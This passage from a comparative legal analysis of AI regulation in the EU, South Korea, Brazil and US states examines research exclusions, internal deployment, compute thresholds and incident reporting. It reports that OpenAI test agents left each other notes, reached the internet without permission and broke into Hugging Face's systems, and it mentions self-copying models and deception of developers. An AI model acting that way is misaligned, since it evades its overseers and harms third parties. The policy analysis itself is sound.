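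Two facts leave some room to argue that the exclusion does not apply. The first is that Hugging Face's servers were real, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits a planned pilot in a hospital much better than an escape. The second is that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, its tests would not obviously come "prior to" release. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the list would impose no duty, because the use is not on it.

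There were earlier warning signs. In mid-May, agents were leaving one another notes during training runs, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed at the time, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant these events were. The EU's list would not have required OpenAI to report them to any authority either.

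In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank CEP, Küsters calls this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release, the stage that Article 2(8) excludes. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators look into crashes of test flights as well as scheduled ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents during pre-release tests.

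Other researchers have the opposite complaint about the exclusion. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may apply to academics who publish code and models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face itself. Both complaints can be valid because the exclusion depends on whether anyone has released the model, not on how dangerous it is. A doctoral student who uploads a small model may therefore have more to fear from the Act than a company that tests a far more capable one in private. A duty to report break-ins to other people's systems, whatever stage the model was at, would meet most of Küsters' concern without burdening the student.

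The other laws would probably give the same result. Korean firms have to check whether a system is high-impact before they offer it to others, and OpenAI was not offering the prototype to anyone. Brazil's bill excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market.

### A company uses AI to build stronger AI

Companies often use a model internally before selling it, or without ever selling it. Of these internal uses, safety researchers worry most about having AI help design and train its successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, abilities could grow faster than people can check them, and the company might lose control of a system that no outsider knew about.

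People still disagree about how near this is. In 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Two months earlier, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. But the legal question can be considered now, because AI already does part of this work.

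In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a preprint from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) asks whether the Act applies when a company uses its AI only internally. He considers the question open but mostly argues that it does. He starts from Article 2, which applies the Act to providers that put an AI system into service. The Act's definition of that phrase includes supply "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives its staff in Paris an AI research agent appears to be putting it into service.

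General-purpose models are a harder case, because Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model also counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A research agent is such a system, since it combines a model with tools for writing code and running experiments.

However, the same recital says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission follows this exception in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes. Pistillo cites the guidelines in support of his reading and quotes the recital's qualification in a footnote. A company's lawyers could argue convincingly either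 way about whether training the next model is "essential" to selling it.

Separately from the exclusion for testing, Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company has specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently, but neither provision defines the two kinds of research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work to develop a product or scale up its production. By analogy, training a model in a laboratory to misbehave, in order to study the misbehaviour, would be scientific research. Developing a system that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product research, and the Act would apply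 to the system.

He admits that the analogy has limits. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as it is at CERN's particle collider, and a new training method can start as a scientific result and become part of a product a month later. His reading of "sole purpose" still seems sound, because a general-purpose model that a company uses for both research and customer service does not have a sole purpose.

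Even if Pistillo is right on every point, Annex III would impose no duty on a company for using AI to build AI, because none of its areas covers that use. The company could have duties if its research agent also assigned tasks to human engineers according to their past performance. The fourth heading of Annex III covers the allocation of work by behaviour or personal traits, so the agent would be high-risk because it manages staff, and the company would have to examine whether the agent treated the engineers fairly. Those duties would not apply if the agent managed only copies of itself.

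South Korea's duties fall on firms that supply AI, or products and services that use it, to others. Brazil's bill would cover systems that a company puts into use itself, but building AI is not among the twelve uses it lists.

### Four gaps

The table gives the results under the EU's list, the widest of the four.

| Situation | Listed use? | On the market or in service? | Who holds a duty under the list | From when |
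|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails in a power network | Yes, if its failure would endanger people | Yes | Provider, and the grid operator as deployer | December 2027, later for some systems |
| Attack on a network with a general-purpose model | No | Yes | Nobody, for the attackers' model | Never |
| Help with a biological weapon | No | Yes | Nobody | Never |
| Agents break out during testing | No | Not the main model | Nobody | Never |
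| AI builds stronger AI inside a company | No, unless it also manages staff | Disputed | The company, but only for managing staff | December 2027, for managing staff |

**Use in place of capability.** In the second and third situations, the danger comes from what the model can do for a user its provider never wanted, and a list of intended uses does not cover that. EU legislators have shown that they can write a rule that does. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation from July 2026, banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban depends partly on purpose, but it also covers a system whose "capabilities" make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for help with weapons is easy to imagine, but the image ban is among the Act's prohibitions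 and outside Annex III, and adding another would take new legislation.

**Scale does not affect classification.** Suppose forty utilities buy the controller from the first example, and one faulty update shuts down all forty networks on the same night. The controller's provider is in the same legal class as the provider of a controller for one village. The Act does not move a system into a stricter category, or bring an unlisted system into the class, however many customers it has or deaths it could cause. The Act defines serious incidents, which include deaths and serious damage to property or the environment, but that definition matters only after something has gone wrong with a system the Act already covers.

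**Duties that begin at sale or deployment** leave a gap in the Hugging Face case and, on some readings, in the case of internal research. Pistillo points out that the narrower reading, which applies the Act to internal AI systems in general but not to those built on general-purpose models, would cover the weaker systems and miss the stronger ones. Companies can also plan around the timing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It sorts the strategies by whether a firm tries to stay out of the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or end up in a lighter category. A developer could try the first by never releasing its strongest model, the second by calling its work science, and the third by ruling out high-risk purposes in its terms of use.

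**No listed victim.** A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask the employer for an explanation because the two have dealt with each other. The 30 or so organisations that GTG-1002 targeted did not need to be Anthropic's customers, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test. People who caught an engineered disease would probably never learn which model helped make it. The EU's Act does protect everyone's health and safety, and anyone may complain to an authority about a breach, but there is no breach where no one has a duty. The Korean Act's main duties also protect the user, who is the attacker in the second and third situations.

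### What Article 7 and the Korean open clause could change

The Commission can add uses to Annex III and the Korean government can add whole areas by decree, so some of these gaps might seem easy to fix.

The Commission could use Article 7 to extend the infrastructure heading to AI systems that search for weaknesses in the networks of power and water companies. The risk would probably be high enough to qualify, but the new entry, like the others, would depend on intended purpose. It would cover security firms that sell such tools to utilities, adding to their paperwork, and would miss a general-purpose model that an attacker uses for the same task.

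Biological weapons and AI that builds AI fit under no existing heading, so Parliament and the Council would have to act to add them. The Commission also cannot use Article 7 to change the exclusions in Article 2, and the July regulation left both research exclusions unchanged.

The Korean open clause allows more, because the government could list biological research, or the development of AI itself, by decree. The current definition covers AI that people use in a listed area, even if its developer did not intend that use, so a general-purpose model that many laboratories relied on might be covered. This would close part of the first gap. However, the clause only lets the government add areas of use, and the ability to help make a weapon is not an area of use. The government could not use the clause to set a number of deaths at which stricter duties begin, or to cover a model that a company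 never offers to others. The duties would also still protect the laboratory as the user and give no role to the public outside it.

Korean policy is also moving towards narrower coverage, with proposals to exclude general-purpose models and to cover only intended uses. If both passed, a decree on biological research would cover specialised laboratory software but not the models that Anthropic's system cards describe.

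Brazil's bill has the most suitable criteria for adding to its list, since regulators could add a use because of its potential for systemic damage, "such as to cybersecurity", or its risks to collective health. But they could add only uses, and couldn't cover tests before release.

### Everyday harm as the proper measure

Defenders of the lists can reply that Annex III should not be faulted for missing biological weapons, because the lists were written for a different purpose. They are meant to protect people whom software treats unfairly in areas such as hiring, credit and exams, and patients and residents whom it puts in danger. Those harms happen now, often to people with little power to object.

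Officials' reading of the EU's Act supports the reply. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk class broadly and insisted that classification should be proportionate, targeted and safety-based. Many of the high-risk duties would also make little sense if they applied to every provider of a model that might help an attacker. Human oversight of each result is sensible for a program that ranks applicants, but nobody can supervise every conversation that a chat assistant has with millions of people. A longer list would probably have met more resistance than the present ones did.

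This seems a complete answer for Colorado, whose Act concerns decisions about consumers. No reader would expect it to protect against a pandemic. The answer is less complete for the EU. The first recital of the EU's Act sets out its purpose, which includes a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not limit that protection to everyday use. The infrastructure entry also shows that the drafters had some large accidents in mind. "High-risk" is a misleading name for a class that can include a program for marking vocational tests but leave out a model whose developer says it could help a beginner make a known weapon.

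The defence also justifies only the list. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face falls outside the EU's Act mainly because of Article 2(8), which applies to the whole Act and was not written with job applicants or exam candidates in mind. A legislator could leave Annex III unchanged and still require a company to report when its agents break into someone else's systems.

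## Separate rules for the most capable models

The EU and South Korea also have rules based on the model itself, regardless of its use, and Brazil's bill would add some. Colorado has none, although California has regulated frontier developers since January 2026 and New York will from January 2027.

### South Korea: Article 32

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act makes no reference to the ten areas in the Act's list. It applies to an AI system whose training compute reaches a line that the government sets by presidential decree. According to Park, the decree sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

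- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A developer can check the first condition from its own records. The second depends on what other developers have built, so a model that meets it in 2026 may no longer do so in 2029, even with the same training compute. The third is close to the second test for high-impact AI but adds the word "broad", and neither includes a scale.

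The only condition in Article 32 is compute. The government added the other two in the decree, narrowing the duty the National Assembly wrote, much as the ministry's guideline narrowed the list of areas. A critic could argue that the Act authorised the government to set the compute threshold but not to add conditions.

The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life cycle. It must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and send the ministry the results. For a general-purpose model, this would probably mean testing whether it can help with a cyberattack, choosing safeguards and tracking misuse after release. The ministry has issued a guideline on the details, but Park finds its obligations broad and ambiguous.

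경향신문 reported that the duty exists because highly advanced AI might get out of control and do grave harm to society. None of the three conditions mentions control, so a model's tendency to evade its developer would count only as part of its risk to life, safety or rights.

Article 32 may apply earlier than the rules for high-impact AI. Article 34 applies "when providing" a high-impact system, but Article 32 has no such words, and ZDNet Korea describes Article 32's duties as starting at the development stage. A company that already sells AI in South Korea might therefore owe these duties for a stronger model that it is still testing. Article 32 would then cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which the EU's list does not cover. This argument is weakened by the Act's definition of a developer as a business that both develops and provides AI, and a prototype that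 stays in a Californian laboratory has no obvious connection with Korea.

As with the duties for high-impact AI, the ministry can fine a developer for a breach only after the developer ignores an order to correct it. Since the fines are low, the ministry's power to order a suspension probably matters more to a large company.

### A rule that may cover no models

Kim Kyung-man of the science ministry said in January that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea. He described the duty as a precaution against much more powerful future systems.

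Park's figures cast some doubt on this. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though he calls such forecasts speculative. Both models came out in 2025, so if the estimates are right, both had passed the compute threshold before the Act took effect. Kim's statement could then be true only if each model failed at least one of the other two conditions. Grok 4 was among the most advanced models of its time, so it is hard to see how it could have failed the second condition. The ministry would have had to believe that it failed the third because it could not have a broad and significant impact on life, safety or rights. Alternatively, officials may have rejected the estimates or never considered them.

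The position became harder to defend in June 2026, when Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help a beginner make a known weapon. If training it took at least 10^26 FLOP, the model would seem to meet all three conditions. As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have named a covered model or withdrawn its January statement, so there is no public sign that Article 32 has applied to anyone.

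The EU's legal safety duties for frontier AI had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's, though Asia News Network reported that officials called the South Korean duties a world first.

Some members of the National Assembly want a different test. In August 2026, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and his co-sponsors proposed letting the state designate models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to 안. A cheaply trained model could then face strict duties because of what it can do. The sponsors argued that the present law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no separate safety rules for dangerous models. They overlooked Article 32, though the mistake is understandable if that article applies to no models.

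Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

Stricter rules would probably go into the Basic Act, the option the presidential council preferred in its November framework. The council is setting up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten tasks for strengthening the national AI action plan, 세계일보 reported.

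### The EU's systemic-risk class

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models in a different chapter from its high-risk list. A general-purpose model falls into the stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Korean threshold.

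The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

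EU law presumes that a model trained with more compute than its threshold belongs under the stricter rules, but the provider can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In South Korea, a model must pass the compute threshold to be covered, and the other conditions can only exclude models. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to be unusually dangerous, the Commission could apply the stricter rules to it, but the Korean ministry could not unless the government lowered the threshold.

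All providers of general-purpose models have to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. In the systemic-risk class, a provider must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks
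- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The recitals give examples that Annex III lacks, including easier access to chemical and biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

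A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help providers comply, names four risks that every signatory in the class must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on its severity. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

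These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Pistillo discusses why it is still unclear whether the rules cover a model that a company uses only internally.

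### Brazil: systemic risk without a number

The Brazilian Senate's text has a section on general-purpose and generative systems but sets no compute threshold for them. It defines systemic risk as the possible adverse effects of these systems with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. A model that helped cause an epidemic would presumably meet this definition, because the right to life is a fundamental right. A widely used model that discriminated against Black Brazilians might also meet it, even if it physically injured no one.

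The developer of a general-purpose or generative system would have to assess the system's expected level of risk, including any systemic risk. This assessment would be optional for other systems. If the developer found a systemic risk, it would have to describe the model, document its tests and record the risks it could not remove before release. Before release, it would also have to use lawfully collected training data, publish a summary of that data and write instructions that other companies could understand. A developer that offered its model for others to build on would have to cooperate with them. Systems that generate synthetic content would have to mark it so that people could check where it came from.

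The weakness of this approach is that the developer makes the first judgment, and the definition includes few measurable criteria. A company might honestly conclude that its chat assistant has no significant impact on fundamental rights, and a regulator would then have to find the model and disagree. Regulators could add details later, but until then a developer could not tell from the text whether a new model belonged in the class.

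### What other American states cover

Colorado's Act does not address the risks of models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries give California some information about companies that use AI to build stronger AI, a use missing from all four area lists.

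Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

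New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act closely follows the Californian law, including its threshold of 10^26 operations, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. ZDNet Korea reported in November that the state had already begun to register the companies the act will cover, and that Australia was also preparing legislation on risk assessments and incident reports. Illinois has a frontier-model statute too, according to the National Law Review.

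### Harm in words and compute in numbers

Every rule in the table except Brazil's uses a number to define which models it covers. Only California and New York also use numbers to define the harm.

| Rule | What brings a model in | How the rule describes the harm | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and the possible impact | Broad and significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights | None |
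| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society, spreading at scale | None |
| Brazil (bill) | The developer's own assessment | Significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights | None |
| California and New York | More than 10^26 operations | Deaths or serious injuries, or property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds | More than 50 people or $1 billion |

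The Korean rule covers a model partly on the basis of severity, so it has the same problem with the word "significant" as the list does. SB 53 doesn't use severity to decide coverage, so a developer in California can tell whether the law applies without predicting whether its model could cause a disaster.

Definitions written in general terms have the advantage that they can cover deaths in unconnected incidents, which SB 53's definition leaves out. If a model gave thousands of people the same dangerous medical advice and 400 of them died over a year, that would count as a broad and significant impact on life under the Korean decree, and the EU's definition would probably include it too.

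Korea also covers AI systems in general, as Park points out, whereas the EU and California regulate only models with a wide range of uses. A specialised program for designing proteins could come under Article 32 if a company used enough compute to train it. California's law would not apply to it, however dangerous its designs were.

### A frontier model inside a hiring product

The list and the model rules can both apply to one product. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A software vendor pays for access and uses the model to build a hiring product that reads applications, ranks them and sends rejections without a recruiter's involvement. An employer buys the product, and a woman applies for a job there.

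In the EU, the model's developer already has the systemic-risk duties. From December 2027, the vendor will be the provider of a high-risk system and the employer will be its deployer. If the product ranks women too low, the vendor is responsible even if the bias came from the model, because the vendor had to test the finished system. The developer must give the vendor enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do.

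The developer is responsible for the model's ability to help with weapons. The vendor of a hiring program has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse in its risk management, but legislators probably didn't mean this to include a recruiter asking the program about pathogens.

The vendor might also train the model further on past hiring decisions. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, it would normally become the provider of a new model only if this used more than a third of the original training compute. Here that means more than 10^26 FLOP, which no ordinary software vendor would use.

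South Korea divides the duties less clearly. The model's developer has the duties in Article 32 if the ministry accepts that its model meets all three conditions. The vendor has the duties for high-impact AI because its product fully automates hiring. As in Park's example, the vendor must protect the employer, not the applicant.

In Korea, the developer and the vendor could also each end up with the other's duties. Park notes that the guidelines do not settle whether a general-purpose model can itself be high-impact, so the developer cannot be sure that it has no hiring duties. Article 32 applies to an "AI system", and the vendor's product is arguably a system whose training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the product rejected hundreds of thousands of people, it could plausibly have a broad and significant impact on fundamental rights. The vendor might then have the frontier duties as well, although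 it cannot examine a model that it reaches only through another company's servers. The sensible reading is that Article 32 applies only to whoever trained the model, and the ministry could say so in its guideline.

Until then, companies have to rely partly on contracts. Lee Geun-woo advises companies that buy AI to secure a right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents, because they may have to prove that someone else carried out a duty. Contracts help less when a product acts by itself, as this one does when it sends rejections. In November, 김 reported criticism that Korean law lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when AI acting on its own causes an accident.

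An American company would find the two sets of duties in different states.

| Question | EU | South Korea | Colorado and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the product for bias? | Vendor | Vendor | Nobody has a specific duty |
| Who explains the rejection to the applicant? | Employer | Nobody clearly has to | Employer, under Colorado's Act |
| Who assesses whether the model could help make a weapon? | Model's developer | Model's developer, if Article 32 covers it | Model's developer, under SB 53 |

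The developer's duties in the last row would be the same if the vendor sold a recipe app built on the same model. The hiring duties would stay the same if the vendor replaced the model with a small one of its own.

### The dispute over compute lines

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, wants South Korea to drop the compute line. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, written while the decree was still a draft, argues that compute measures the resources that went into a model and says little about what happens when people use it. It adds several practical objections:

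- Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a line that catches large language models may miss powerful vision models, and a lower one would catch many harmless systems.
- Small adjustments after the main training can greatly change what a model does while adding little compute.
- Chips and training methods improve, so any fixed number soon becomes outdated.

Korean companies made a similar complaint when the Act took effect. One industry representative told ZDNet Korea that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous to society, and another thought it hasty to treat a model as a danger because it makes good deepfakes. The ministry replied that compute was one way to anticipate future risks, not an absolute test. ZDNet Korea noted that nobody had proposed an alternative criterion.

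The ministry's answer resembles the best defence of compute thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but a good first filter, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. On this view, a threshold should determine which models get a closer look, and tests should determine what precautions they need. It doesn't matter much if some models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, as long as the first duty is light, such as notifying a regulator.

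Using a compute threshold as a first filter answers the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models better than the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. The filter can't catch dangerous models below the threshold, and better training methods will let developers get the same abilities from less compute. The EU can address this directly because it has the power to designate models below its threshold. South Korea's only option is to lower its threshold by decree, which would also bring in harmless models.

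ITIF would replace the line with testing after release. It wants South Korea's AI Safety Institute to test deployed models in high-impact sectors, collect reports of failures and publish its findings. These tests could catch problems that laboratory tests miss, as when a model answers medical questions well in trials but confuses real patients. They would suit the hiring product for the same reason.

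Rules that apply only after a model's release come too late to prevent the worst harms. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous from the day it is released, and if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no regulator can recall the copies. Testing after release also could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which was mostly carried out by an unreleased prototype. Thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training can apply before a model is finished, but only if the law attaches duties to that stage.

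Park argues that Korea should reconsider the line, though he does not call for abandoning it, because the compute a model uses while working now matters as much as the compute used to train it. A model can work through a hard problem at length before answering, or try many solutions and keep the best. Park cites research by Charlie Snell and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2025, which found that extra compute at this stage can improve results more than a larger model would. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and given a hundred times longer on each problem may do as well as a rival's larger model, but only the larger model could cross the Korean line.

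A threshold based on compute at the time of use would be hard to set. The same model would fall above or below it depending on whether a customer paid for long answers, and its developer could not know beforehand what customers would buy. It would be more workable to keep the threshold based on training compute, set it low enough to allow for the effect of extra compute at the time of use, and require developers to test each covered model with as much working time as a determined user could afford.

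Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. The break-in at Hugging Face by a mass of agents supports Park's argument, since a company can run many copies of a model without adding to its training compute. Anthropic based its judgments about weapons on tests of what its models could do, which supports those who think compute is not an adequate measure by itself. South Korea's experience is evidence against the claim that a compute threshold is at least easy to verify. Epoch's estimates are hard to reconcile with the ministry's January statement, and without the developers' records an outsider cannot tell whether Epoch and the ministry disagreed about the compute or only about the other two conditions.
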